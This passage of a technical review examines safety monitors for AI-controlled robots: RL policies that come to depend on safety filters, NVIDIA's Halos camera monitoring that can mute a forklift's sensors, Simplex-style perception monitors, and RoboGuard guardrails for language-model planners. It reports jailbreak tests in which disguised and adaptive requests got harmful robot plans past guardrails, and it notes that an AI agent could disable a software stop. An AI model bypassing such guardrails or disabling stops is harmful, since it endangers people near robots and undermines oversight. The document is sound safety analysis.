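| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies "sometimes" become dependent on the monitor. Chance plays a large part, since runs with the same settings but different random starting values gave different results. Penalising overrides made dependence less likely but did not prevent it in two-dimensional docking. Monitors that modify commands also tended to need more training data than those that switch controllers, because they keep the policy away from the boundary, where it would learn the most about danger. The most effective method overall was to train without a monitor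 and penalise safety violations, which is practical only where a crash does no harm.

Later research mostly treats the policy and its filter as a single system. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a policy should train on the system it will run on, including the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that such a policy, trained for long enough, performs as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The policy in *Turning Safety into Competence* learns to avoid unnecessary overrides from their consequences. *FAITH* (2026) similarly leaves safety out of the policy's reward and lets the policy adapt to a learned filter.

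On this view, dependence on the filter is harmless as long as the filter is always on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an idea of how much control can worsen without it. Without the override and its penalty, a measure of how far the system strayed from its target roughly doubled for a pole balanced on a cart and tripled for a quadrotor.

*CBF-RL* (2025) reports the opposite outcome on a real G1 humanoid. After training with a barrier-function filter, the robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs even when its developers removed the filter. The training also rewarded safer actions, which may explain the difference, since Hamilton and colleagues found that penalties reduce dependence on the filter. However, removing the filter leaves the primary controller unmonitored.

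Even with a permanent filter, a policy's dependence on the filter affects safety, because it determines how often the filter has to correct the policy. Suppose a filter misses one in 100,000 of the corrections needed for safety. If the policy needs one such correction an hour, the robot has an unsafe moment about once every 100,000 hours. If it needs one every second, that happens about every 28 hours. The proof of optimal performance also requires the same filter in training and in use. If a factory later raises the minimum distance from 0.5 to 0.8 metres, or mutes the filter for maintenance, the policy is running in a system it was not trained on.

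### Filters and certified stops

A certified stop relies on the scanner detecting an object, the safety PLC responding and the brakes holding, all of which engineers can test separately. SHIELD relies on software that groups laser measurements into obstacles, a camera that tracks the robot's position, a learned model of the robot's walking errors, an optimisation that finishes on time and a walking controller that follows the corrected command. An error in any of these can make the "nearest safe command" unsafe. The filter's rule is short, but the model and state estimates behind it are much harder to verify than a distance threshold.

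If a filter handled ordinary encounters with a certified stop as backup, the stop would halt the robot before the filter had done anything. In the Siemens cell, a person could walk nearly 1.8 metres before the G1 reached a balanced stand, so a certified stop would have to trigger from farther away than that. The filter in the example does not begin to slow a robot approaching a stationary person at 1.5 metres per second until they are 1.25 metres apart. A humanoid can therefore use a filter to work close to people only if the filter itself, including the software that detects them, is reliable enough to count as a safety function.

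## AI perception inside the safety function: NVIDIA's Halos

A certified laser scanner measures distance, but it cannot tell a person from a pallet. A robot that reaches into shelves while people walk past needs a monitor that can, and so far machine learning is the only practical way to recognise people in a cluttered warehouse. Engineers add a monitor so that safety doesn't depend on software nobody can fully verify, but a monitor that uses machine learning contains a neural network with the same problem.

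In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and software for building such monitors. Agility Robotics is using it for human detection in its Digit robot.

### From camera image to command

Halos runs on a computer module called IGX Thor. The main processors run the neural networks. The functional safety island, a small section of the same chip with its own power supply and clocks, runs safety logic. Damage to the whole chip would still make both fail, which is known as a common cause failure.

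The general safety standard IEC 61508 grades equipment by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 2 allows the same rate of dangerous failures as PL d, and SIL 3 the same rate as PL e. In a February 2026 product brief, NVIDIA describes the chip as compatible with up to SIL 2 for random hardware failures, and the island with up to SIL 3. *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026) calls the island certified, but NVIDIA's term is "SIL 3 capable". A capable part is suitable for a SIL 3 system, but the finished system still needs its own assessment.

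NVIDIA also cites 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety, 7 million lines of safety-assessed code and more than 22,000 safety mechanisms on the chip. These vendor figures describe effort and protection against hardware faults, but none of them measures how often the cameras miss a person.

One part of Halos, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, is a reference design that monitors robots through cameras mounted on the building. It has four main parts:

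1. **Camera pipeline:** neural networks detect and track people and vehicles, and turn their movements into events, such as a person entering a marked zone.
2. **Safety AI Monitor:** this program checks the camera images and reports any camera whose images have become unfamiliar or degraded.
3. **Safety Event Integrator:** it combines events from several cameras, forwards those that reach a high confidence threshold, and discards any that arrive too late.
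4. **Safety Decision Maker:** a state machine, which is a program that moves between a few defined states by fixed rules, sends the robot a command to stop, change speed or mute its onboard safety system.

The decision maker is small enough for engineers to check every state. But its rules act on the neural networks' outputs, so a correct rule can still produce a dangerous command when those outputs are wrong. Isolating the decision maker on the safety island is also optional, and NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* describes versions that run it on the main processor. Even when the decision maker runs on the safety island, the event integrator stays on the main processor.

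### Muting a forklift inside a trailer

NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers at a warehouse dock. In the narrow trailer, its onboard sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. Loading 26 pallets into a trailer 13.6 metres long would take about 24 minutes of driving inside the trailer at 0.25 metres per second, compared with about 6 minutes at 1 metre per second.

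NVIDIA's solution is to mute the forklift's safety system while the cameras report that nobody is nearby. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the decision maker sends the mute command when three conditions are true:

- The forklift is in the trailer.
- The number of people counted in the trailer is zero.
- Nobody is in the restricted area around the entrance.

If any of these becomes false, the decision maker switches the onboard safety system back on.

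The system counts people as they cross a virtual line across the trailer's entrance, adding one when the cameras detect someone entering and subtracting one when they detect someone leaving. A single error can therefore persist long after the crossing. The table shows what could happen if the cameras briefly lost track of a worker who was leaving and counted him twice.

| Event | People in the trailer | Count |
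|---|---|---|
| Two workers walk in | 2 | 2 |
| One walks out, and the cameras count him twice | 1 | 0 |
| The restricted area is empty and the forklift drives in | 1 | 0, so the forklift's safety system is muted |

Discarding bad data can cause the same error. If the event integrator drops a late report of someone entering, the count stays too low unless another event corrects it. The high confidence threshold reduces needless stops, but it can also filter out a person who was only partly visible to the cameras. A system integrator could make the system safer by also using the cameras to detect people throughout the trailer, so a mistake at the entrance would not remain in the count.

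A failing camera creates a similar problem, because the decision maker discards events from any camera that the Safety AI Monitor has flagged as unreliable, including a report that someone has just walked in. NVIDIA's launch article says that a degraded image makes the system reactivate the forklift's onboard safety. However, the *Integration Guide* lists the failure of all sensors, but not of a single sensor, among the faults that force this response. A company that installs the system would need to test what happens when one camera fails while the forklift is muted.

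NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe another gap, involving a new component that checks whether the perception software is working properly. When this component finds a fault, the decision maker ignores incoming events and does not command a safe state, so a forklift that is already muted could stay muted. NVIDIA calls the component a preview and warns that it has not validated this behaviour for safety use. The whole blueprint is an early-access release, and some of its features are not ready for production. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* says that the trailer application supports only one forklift, because with several the system may not reliably match a command to the right vehicle.

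A laser scanner stops the robot if its cable breaks. By default, NVIDIA's example program for receiving commands on the forklift side waits almost a minute after the last message before it reports a fault, and a person could walk more than 80 metres in that time. Even the shortest setting waits 5 seconds, or 8 metres of walking. If the connection fails while the forklift is muted, a command to unmute it cannot arrive. A safer interface would make each mute command expire after a fraction of a second unless the decision maker renewed it.

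### Adding protection and removing it

The effect of a missed detection depends on what the AI is allowed to do. If it can only add stops, the forklift's own sensors remain active when the cameras miss someone, but if it can mute those sensors, the same mistake removes their protection.

Suppose that the onboard sensors miss one in 10,000 people who come near the forklift, and the cameras miss one in 1,000.

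| Arrangement | When nothing protects the person | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard sensors alone | The onboard sensors miss them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cameras add stops | Both miss them | At most 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million if the misses are independent |
| Cameras permit muting | The cameras miss them, or detect them but the onboard sensors then miss them | About 11 in 10,000 |

With these numbers, a person is 11 times as likely to go undetected with muting as with the onboard sensors alone. Better cameras would reduce the difference but could not eliminate it. If they missed only one person in 100,000, the miss rate would still be 1.1 in 10,000 with muting, compared with 1 in 10,000 without it.

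Muting also requires more evidence than stopping. The system can stop if one camera detects one person, but before muting it has to be right about every place where someone could be, including the gap behind the last row of pallets.

NVIDIA's second example uses cameras to add protection. The decision maker slows Digit down when a person is between 1 and 2 metres away, and triggers an emergency stop when they are closer than 1 metre. If the cameras miss someone, Digit's onboard human detection can still respond. These distances appear too short when a person is walking towards the robot, because a humanoid needs time to reach a balanced stand. A needless stop could also make Digit fall.

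If workers already mute the forklift's onboard sensors by hand without checking for people, AI-controlled muting should be compared with that practice rather than with the sensors alone, and it may be safer. But the company should then show how often workers would otherwise bypass the sensors, because AI-controlled muting has its own risk, which depends on how often the cameras miss a person.

### Checking the perception system

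The Safety AI Monitor is meant to detect when the camera pipeline is unreliable. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, the monitor first records the normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, colour and level of detail of each camera's images. During operation it compares new images with this reference and can detect a covered lens, fog, poor focus, bad lighting, a lost connection or corrupted video. At startup it sensibly treats every camera as untrusted until a series of its images has passed the checks.

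NVIDIA describes some of these unusual images as out-of-distribution, a machine-learning term that usually refers to inputs unlike the data that trained a network. The Safety AI Monitor instead compares an image with that camera's normal view, and the two comparisons can give different results. If workers start wearing bulky reflective suits that were not in the person detector's training data, the images may still have their usual brightness and sharpness. The monitor would accept them even though the detector misses the workers. Likewise, if a camera faces a dark corner where the detector has always worked badly, the monitor treats the darkness as normal.

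A monitor that checks image quality therefore cannot catch a missed person in a clear image. Another approach is to predict the detector's mistakes directly. For example, a second network can compare the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a general-purpose vision network, and reject the image if the two differ too much.

A useful way to test either approach is to fix the false-alarm rate and then measure what share of people the detector finds in the images the monitor accepts. Suppose a detector looks at 1,000 images with one person in each and finds the person in 900 of them. The monitor wrongly rejects 5% of those 900 images.

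| Misses the monitor catches | Images accepted | People missed in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 945 | 90, or 9.5% |
| 70 of 100 | 885 | 30, or 3.4% |

The first monitor barely helps, because most of the detector's mistakes occur in images that look normal. The second is much better, but it still accepts 30 images in which the detector missed a person. It is also another learned component, and someone has to establish how often it fails.

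Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be a practical problem, because at ten images a second the monitor would wrongly reject one every two seconds on average. The monitor can require several bad images in a row before it acts, but this slows its reaction. NVIDIA's monitor reports a change only after the condition has lasted for some time, but its description doesn't give the length of this delay or the false-alarm and detection rates.

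NVIDIA is also developing a tool that may provide some of this evidence. It runs the software in simulated warehouses, where the true position of every person is known, and checks whether each alarm started and ended at the right time. Such tests can cover many dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but simulated people and lighting may be easier for the detector to handle than those in a real warehouse.

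### A monitor that does not rely on AI

Perception Simplex avoids the problem by keeping machine learning out of the monitor. It applies the Simplex idea to a self-driving car's perception. A neural network detects obstacles and plans the route, while a conventional program checks for obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the conventional program finds an obstacle that the network missed, it stops the car.

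The program only groups lidar points into objects, so it can tell that something is there but not what it is. This simplicity allows a proof of what it will detect. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be found if its height y satisfies:

y ≥ k·x + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, the program is certain to find a 0.5-metre-high obstacle from 20 metres away, but a 0.3-metre one only from 10 metres. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop in time for the taller obstacle from 43 km/h, but for the lower one only from 28 km/h. The proof therefore also sets a maximum safe speed.

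However, the program also stops the vehicle for obstacles that pose no danger. It has no information about where the lanes are, so a parked car in the next lane can trigger a stop. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these stops by letting the monitor use some of the neural network's outputs. They note that safety standards for cars and aircraft normally prohibit this, and set out conditions under which they believe it is acceptable.

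### When a monitor may use AI outputs

The conditions depend on how information flows through the software. In this example, the monitor guards against mistakes by the learned obstacle detector, so the conditions depend on how any other output is connected to that detector.

| AI output | Connection to the obstacle detector | May the monitor use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lane positions | Neither output feeds into the other | Yes |
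| Preprocessed sensor data | The detector uses it | No, because one fault could mislead both the detector and the monitor |
| The planned route | It depends on the detector's output | Excluded, because it would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

Bansal and colleagues prove that using lane positions preserves the original guarantee. If the obstacle detector fails but the lane detector is correct, the monitor still prevents a collision. The proof also requires the rest of the software to pass information without loops and to end in a single driving command.

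In the test system, the monitor uses lane positions to sort obstacles into three zones. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. Here the AI can reduce the monitor's response, as it does when it mutes the forklift.

The lane detector can therefore make the monitor less safe if it fails at the same time as the obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues calculate this risk from three probabilities. A lane fault leads directly to a faulty driving command with probability f₁, an unmonitored obstacle fault does so with probability f₂, and a lane fault misleads the monitor with probability f₃. The last column uses made-up values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5.

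| Design | Chance of a faulty driving command when both detectors fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁·f₂ | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂·f₃ − f₁·f₂·f₃ | 51% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but in this example it is five times the risk with Perception Simplex. If a lane fault always misled the monitor, the monitor would provide no protection in this situation. They reply that neither design guarantees safety when both detectors fail, and that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger. This is a fair account of the guarantee, but Perception Simplex could still have stopped for the obstacle, so the practical loss may be large.

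How much this matters depends on how often the two detectors fail together. The proof requires only that neither feeds into the other, so they can share a camera, and low sun could blind both at once. In the tests, both outputs came from a single end-to-end driving network, so a fault in a shared part of the network could also affect both.

The monitor can also send information back to the neural network. If the network's plan is unsafe, the monitor reports where the obstacle is and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. This step does not weaken the guarantee, because nothing reaches the car's controls without passing the check. The guarantee still requires that the check never approves an unsafe plan and that a safe action is always available.

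### Results in simulated driving

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each situation. They made the neural network overlook a stationary obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Collided in every run | Finished every run |
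| Perception Simplex | Stopped in every run | Finished 10% of runs |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped in every run | Finished 70% of runs |

Nothing collided with the obstacle near the lane, so all of Perception Simplex's stops there were unnecessary. Lane information prevented most of them. The car still took about 15 seconds to finish, compared with 10.5 seconds with the neural network alone, because it released the accelerator near the obstacle.

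A separate simulation tested requests for a new plan. The car finished 29 of 39 runs despite an obstacle in its lane, because it changed lanes before the monitor had to brake. No test combined these requests with the lane information, because the driving network in the first simulator could not accept constraints from the monitor.

These results support the basic idea, but they cover only stationary obstacles, perfect sensors and lanes that the network detects correctly. The guarantee also holds when an obstacle moves away from the car, which makes it useful on a motorway. It does not cover the most important case in a warehouse, where a person steps into the robot's path.

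If the analysis were applied to the trailer, it would treat the building's cameras as separate from the forklift's own perception, because neither feeds into the other. But the guarantee would protect against a mistake by the forklift only if the cameras correctly detected whether anyone was there.

### Inspections and standards

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the trailer application a "safety concept, inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German testing and certification company. A safety concept describes hazards and planned safeguards. An inspection can find mistakes in it, but does not certify an installed system or measure how often its cameras miss people. NVIDIA tells readers to consult the certification documents for the exact configuration and scope of any approval.

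GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* reported at the launch that TÜV Rheinland was checking whether IGX Thor, the Halos operating software and the sensor connection were ready for certification. Another testing company, TÜV SÜD, had already certified the core software under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. This certification is useful evidence that the software runs reliably, but it does not establish that a neural network running on it recognises a worker behind a pallet.

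NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection lab that checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly. The lab issues an inspection certificate, which the customer takes to an outside agency for final certification. This way, customers don't each need to have the same components assessed again. But an error in a shared assessment could affect every product that relies on it, so the outside agency needs to examine the person detector itself as well as NVIDIA's paperwork.

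There is little established guidance on how to do that. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI and functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI-controlled machines, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and assess it with existing safety standards.
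- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that fill the gaps.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

A network that detects people is probably in Class II at best, because engineers can test it extensively but cannot write a complete specification of what a person looks like. TR 5469 also contains only guidance, with no binding requirements for a manufacturer to meet, although NVIDIA says its lab is helping Agility meet "rigorous standards" that include it.

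ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the same subject, is meant to be firmer. In June 2026 NVIDIA still described it as upcoming. NVIDIA leads the work on the specification, and its blueprint already includes documentation to support it. NVIDIA's experience is useful in that work, but the company would also benefit from requirements that its products can easily meet. The European Union's rules for learned safety components apply separately.

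### Whether AI belongs in the monitor

The best argument for AI monitors is that conventional ones leave some people unprotected. A laser scanner cannot detect a person behind a rack, and NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* notes that cameras mounted on the building can see past walls and loads that block the robot's own sensors. A monitor that recognises people can also avoid many false activations. An AI monitor with a small but measured miss rate could prevent more injuries than a certified scanner that workers regularly mute.

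The argument against this is that the safety case would again rest on a component that nobody can verify. Redundant processors and self-tests do not prevent missed detections. A second network that monitors the first can help only if it fails in different situations. The software around the networks also creates new ways to fail, such as the trailer count that stays wrong after a single error.

The case for using AI to add stops is strong, at least on machines that can stop safely. Using it to permit muting requires much better evidence, and a conventional method may be available instead, since the trailer has only one entrance. With a restart interlock, a worker would check that the trailer is empty before the forklift started, and a certified scanner at the entrance could then stop the forklift if anyone tried to enter. Muting would be needed only briefly, while the forklift passed the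 scanner.

An open warehouse aisle has no such entrance. People can step out from between racks at any point, and nobody can confirm that the aisle is empty before a robot drives in. AI perception is much more useful there, but it is also harder to show that the cameras will detect everyone, because there are more places where a person can be hidden.

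## Robots that take instructions through language models

A monitor that detected every person in the aisle would still miss some hazards. Suppose a kitchen robot lifts a hot pan, carries it slowly across the room and gently sets it on a plastic food container. Nobody is nearby, and the robot's speed and grip force stay within their limits, but the plastic melts and may catch fire. A laser scanner or a distance-based safety filter would allow every movement, because the danger comes from what the objects are.

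A warehouse robot that parks in front of a fire exit creates a hazard by standing still, which is normally safe. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the example of a hot cup of coffee, which a robot should not hand to a child but could hand to an adult in the same way.

Hazards are harder to foresee when a robot takes instructions in ordinary language, because nobody can list every possible request and check it in advance. A large language model turns a request such as "tidy the kitchen" into a plan, often a series of calls to fixed functions such as "go to" or "pick up".

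Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but this training mostly concerns text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares how current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respond to five unsafe tasks in text and when they control a two-armed robot. Its tests included 864 trials on a physical robot, and it concludes that refusal in text does not carry over to robot control.

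### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a monitor called RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plans before the robot carries them out. It works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes a few general rules and describes the functions the robot can perform. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
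2. As the robot works, it builds a map that lists the places it can go, the routes between them and the objects it can reach from each place.
3. A second language model applies each general rule to the current map and writes specific rules for that scene. It never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot directly persuade it to drop a rule.
4. A conventional program checks the proposed plan against the specific rules and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

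The specific rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what may happen and in what order. Suppose a fire alarm is sounding and the robot can go to a corridor, a storeroom or an exit doorway. From the rule against harming people, the second model might write:

G ¬goto(exit_doorway)

In the rule G ¬goto(doorway), G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to the doorway. U means "until", so the rule ¬goto(laboratory) U inspect(laboratory_door) keeps the robot out of the laboratory until it has inspected the door.

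The program joins all the rules and converts them into an automaton, a kind of state machine. It then checks the plan one action at a time. If the plan is to visit the storeroom and then the exit doorway, the first action leads to an acceptable state and the second to an unacceptable one, so the plan fails the check.

RoboGuard is designed to follow the user's plan as far as the safety rules allow. However, the published algorithm returns the original plan only if the whole plan passes. Otherwise, it returns only the safety rules as the basis for what the robot does. If a robot is told to fetch a box and then wait in the doorway, and waiting there breaks a rule, it might not fetch the box either.

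Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the specific rules, whatever plan the first model proposed. As in a Simplex design, nobody has to verify the component that makes the plan. But the proof covers only the rules the second model wrote, so the robot is safe only if those rules match what the designer meant.

### Tests with harmful requests

The main tests used seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Ravichandran and colleagues worded the request for each one in ten ways and tried every version in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 runs per type of request. Some requests were direct and others were disguised to get past the planning model's own training. In the hardest tests, the attacker could also adapt the requests to RoboGuard.

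| Type of request | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Disguised with a template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Disguised automatically | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adapted to RoboGuard's responses | – | 2.5% |
| Adapted with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. On a physical wheeled robot, all 35 automatically disguised requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, though 35 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of a few percent. Ravichandran and colleagues report a failure rate under 3% even in adversarial settings, but this does not hold for an attacker who can see the specific rules (3.8%) or the full internal state.

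The remaining failures occurred because the second model did not write the right rules. Some tests, for example, required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. It also had trouble with rules about the order of events. In the office-building tests, the failure rate was 4.3% when the model reasoned step by step before writing and 12.8% when it did not. Making the version without reasoning more random raised its failure rate to 25.7%. The proof applies equally to all three versions.

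The rules also depend on the map. If the map lists a pan but not that it is hot, the second model has no basis for forbidding the robot to place it on plastic. In one physical test, the robot was told to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard initially let it explore because there was nobody on the map, and could write a rule against the collision later because the robot had detected someone. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would lead to safety failures and that preventing this requires separate safeguards for perception.

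### Benchmarks of a robot's judgement

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well AI models judge physical danger. In the first version, models answer questions about text and images. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines the score as how often a model's verdict of safe or unsafe agrees with human judgement.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) used this benchmark to test constitutions, which are rules in ordinary language that developers add to a model's prompt. For one constitution, automatic revisions raised the model's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%, but it still disagreed in almost one case in five.

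The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, includes videos in which the model has to predict when to intervene. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, its newest planning model for robots, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it outperforms its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They present these results in charts and refer readers to a separate safety report. They also say the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear.

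*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post by the vendor Labellerr, states that ER 1.6 outperformed the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on text scenarios and 10% on video scenarios based on injury reports. Such comparisons help a developer choose between models, but a safety engineer also needs to know how often the better model is wrong.

Hansen and Xu do give figures for a related skill, finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time, so such an error could matter a great deal if the event is someone stepping in front of the robot.

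A third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a planning model that directs a second model, which moves the robot. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Another benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (2026), also tests more than whether a model obeys or refuses. Its six possible responses include asking a question, continuing under stated constraints and calling for human help. This wider range suits the kitchen example, where the best response is usually to put the pan somewhere else.

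These benchmarks still leave out much of what can go wrong during physical work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists gaps in current tests, including changes in the surroundings and faults that occur at particular moments.

### Checking the robot while it acts

A plan can become unsafe after the robot has started, for example if someone walks up while the arm is moving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a runtime governance layer that keeps checking the robot as it works. The layer sits between the AI that plans and the software that moves the robot.

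Each of the robot's skills, such as grasping, comes with a description of its risks, the permissions it requires and the conditions for using it. When the AI requests a skill, a safety layer compares the request with a written policy. It can allow the request, refuse it, refer it to a person or modify it, for example by lowering the speed. During the movement, the layer checks for policy violations and decides whether to let the robot continue, pause it, stop it or return it to an earlier safe state.

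Qin and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated arm with a mobile base, in 1,000 trials for each method they compared. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions and no authorised ones. Once a movement had begun, it detected 61.3% of violations. Unsafe movements continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% when nothing monitored the movement. The layer also recovered from 90.7% of failures.

The detection rate is weak evidence of how a monitor would perform on a real robot, because Qin and colleagues largely set it in advance. Their simulated monitor detected each violation with a fixed probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the type of environment. These settings average 60%, almost the same as the measured rate.

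The monitor did worst at detecting people close to the robot, with a detection rate of 24.8%. It checked for them in only one of the four environments, the one designated as shared with people. If it detected 90% of them in a quarter of the trials and none in the rest, its overall rate would be 22.5%. Qin and colleagues call this weakness a calibration problem. A real workplace may not divide neatly into areas with and without people.

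They also compared the layer with their own version of RoboGuard, which detected no violations during movement because they had built it without monitoring for that stage. The original RoboGuard can generate new rules when its map changes, as it did when the physical robot found a person, so this comparison probably understates what the original can do.

The governance layer's checks before each action take less than a microsecond in the simulation, though sending messages between programs on a real robot would add to that time. The checks are fast because they only compare declared values with written rules, so the layer cannot infer that a hot pan will melt plastic. Someone has to have written a rule about it, or a more complex model has to detect the danger.

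### A complex monitor above a simple one

A monitor that interprets the scene is, like NVIDIA's AI cameras, too complex to verify. In the RoboGuard tests, GPT-4o both planned the robot's actions and wrote the safety rules, so it may miss the same hazard in both roles. Another model could check the monitor, but someone would then have to establish that that model was reliable.

Designers usually build these systems in layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines reasoning about the meaning of an action with lower-level physical safety systems, such as collision avoidance. Qin and colleagues also recommend leaving the fastest safety responses to the robot's controllers or hardware. A simple device then enforces limits on distance, speed and force, and the complex monitor handles only hazards that cannot be defined by such limits.

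This division also suits the monitors' different speeds. Each RoboGuard check needs one language-model call of about 4,300 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). If a call takes two seconds, a person can walk 3.2 metres before it finishes. That delay is acceptable when deciding where to put a pan, but too long for stopping an arm before it hits someone.

As with NVIDIA's cameras, the layers protect people from physical contact as long as the complex monitor can add restrictions but cannot mute the scanner. But the reply is incomplete for harms that depend on meaning, because the scanner cannot catch the pan if the complex monitor misses it. Suppose a robot receives a harmful request once every 100 hours and the monitor misses 2.3% of them. The robot would carry out a harmful plan about once every 4,300 hours, which is about 230 times the rate of dangerous equipment failures that PL d allows.

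Engineers can reduce their reliance on the complex monitor by turning known hazards into simple rules. They can mark the fire exit as a permanent no-parking zone on the robot's map. They can put a temperature sensor in the gripper and let the robot set hot objects down only on the stove or a metal rack. The language model would then have to judge only the hazards nobody had anticipated, although those are the hardest to test.

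Refusing an action is not always safe either. A rule that stops the robot from entering the doorway does not help if the robot is already standing there and needs a command to leave. Qin and colleagues make their governance layer halt all actions if the layer crashes, but they warn that this can cause failures in time-critical work. For example, a humanoid halted in mid-stride could fall.

The simple device also has to stay outside the AI's control. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) examines AI agents that write and run their own robot programs and can access the computer's files and command line. If a stop runs through software that the AI can change, the AI could disable the stop, even by accident.

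### Extending the idea to advanced AI

Some researchers want to use verified monitors for advanced AI in general, including systems far more capable than today's robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. Developers would have to demonstrate such guarantees above certain levels of risk or capability.

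The proof for ground robots by Mitsch and colleagues has the same structure. Its world model is a set of equations for how the robot and the obstacles move, its specification is passive safety, and KeYmaera checks the proof. A gatekeeper for advanced AI would allow only actions that had passed this kind of check.

The British research funder ARIA set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. It began in mid-2024 and has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led it at first and is now its technical advisor. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, has taken over as director.

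The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its world model and its definition of harm. To rule out the accident with the pan, the world model must include heat and the melting point of plastic. Ruling out the blocked fire exit requires a model of how people leave a building and a careful definition of harm, since a blocked exit injures nobody until there is a fire. If the model or the definition omits these details, the verifier could approve a valid proof that both actions are safe, even though neither is.

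In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. She proposes helping people examine these closely, with tools that search for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI can do the difficult work of finding a proof, while a small, trusted program checks it. People can then spend their time judging whether the proof is about the right thing.

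Ammann wants the world model to represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify. A specification could then limit how much more likely harm could be than if the AI did nothing. A robot parked in the fire exit would fail this test if it raised the chance of someone being trapped by more than that limit. While the system runs, a monitor would also check whether new observations fit the world model, much as ModelPlex does for a robot.

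This answer is reasonable where experts can identify the important causes of harm and agree on an acceptable risk. It is less convincing for a home robot, because the people who review the model may overlook the same unusual hazard as the people who wrote it. The runtime check might detect the melting plastic, but only after the robot had put the pan down.

The programme has since moved away from physical machines. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says AI advanced faster than he expected, so he saw less value in funding a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to verification tools. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and the programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI.

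The main application of ARIA's programme is cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, but existing projects will run to their scheduled completion. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

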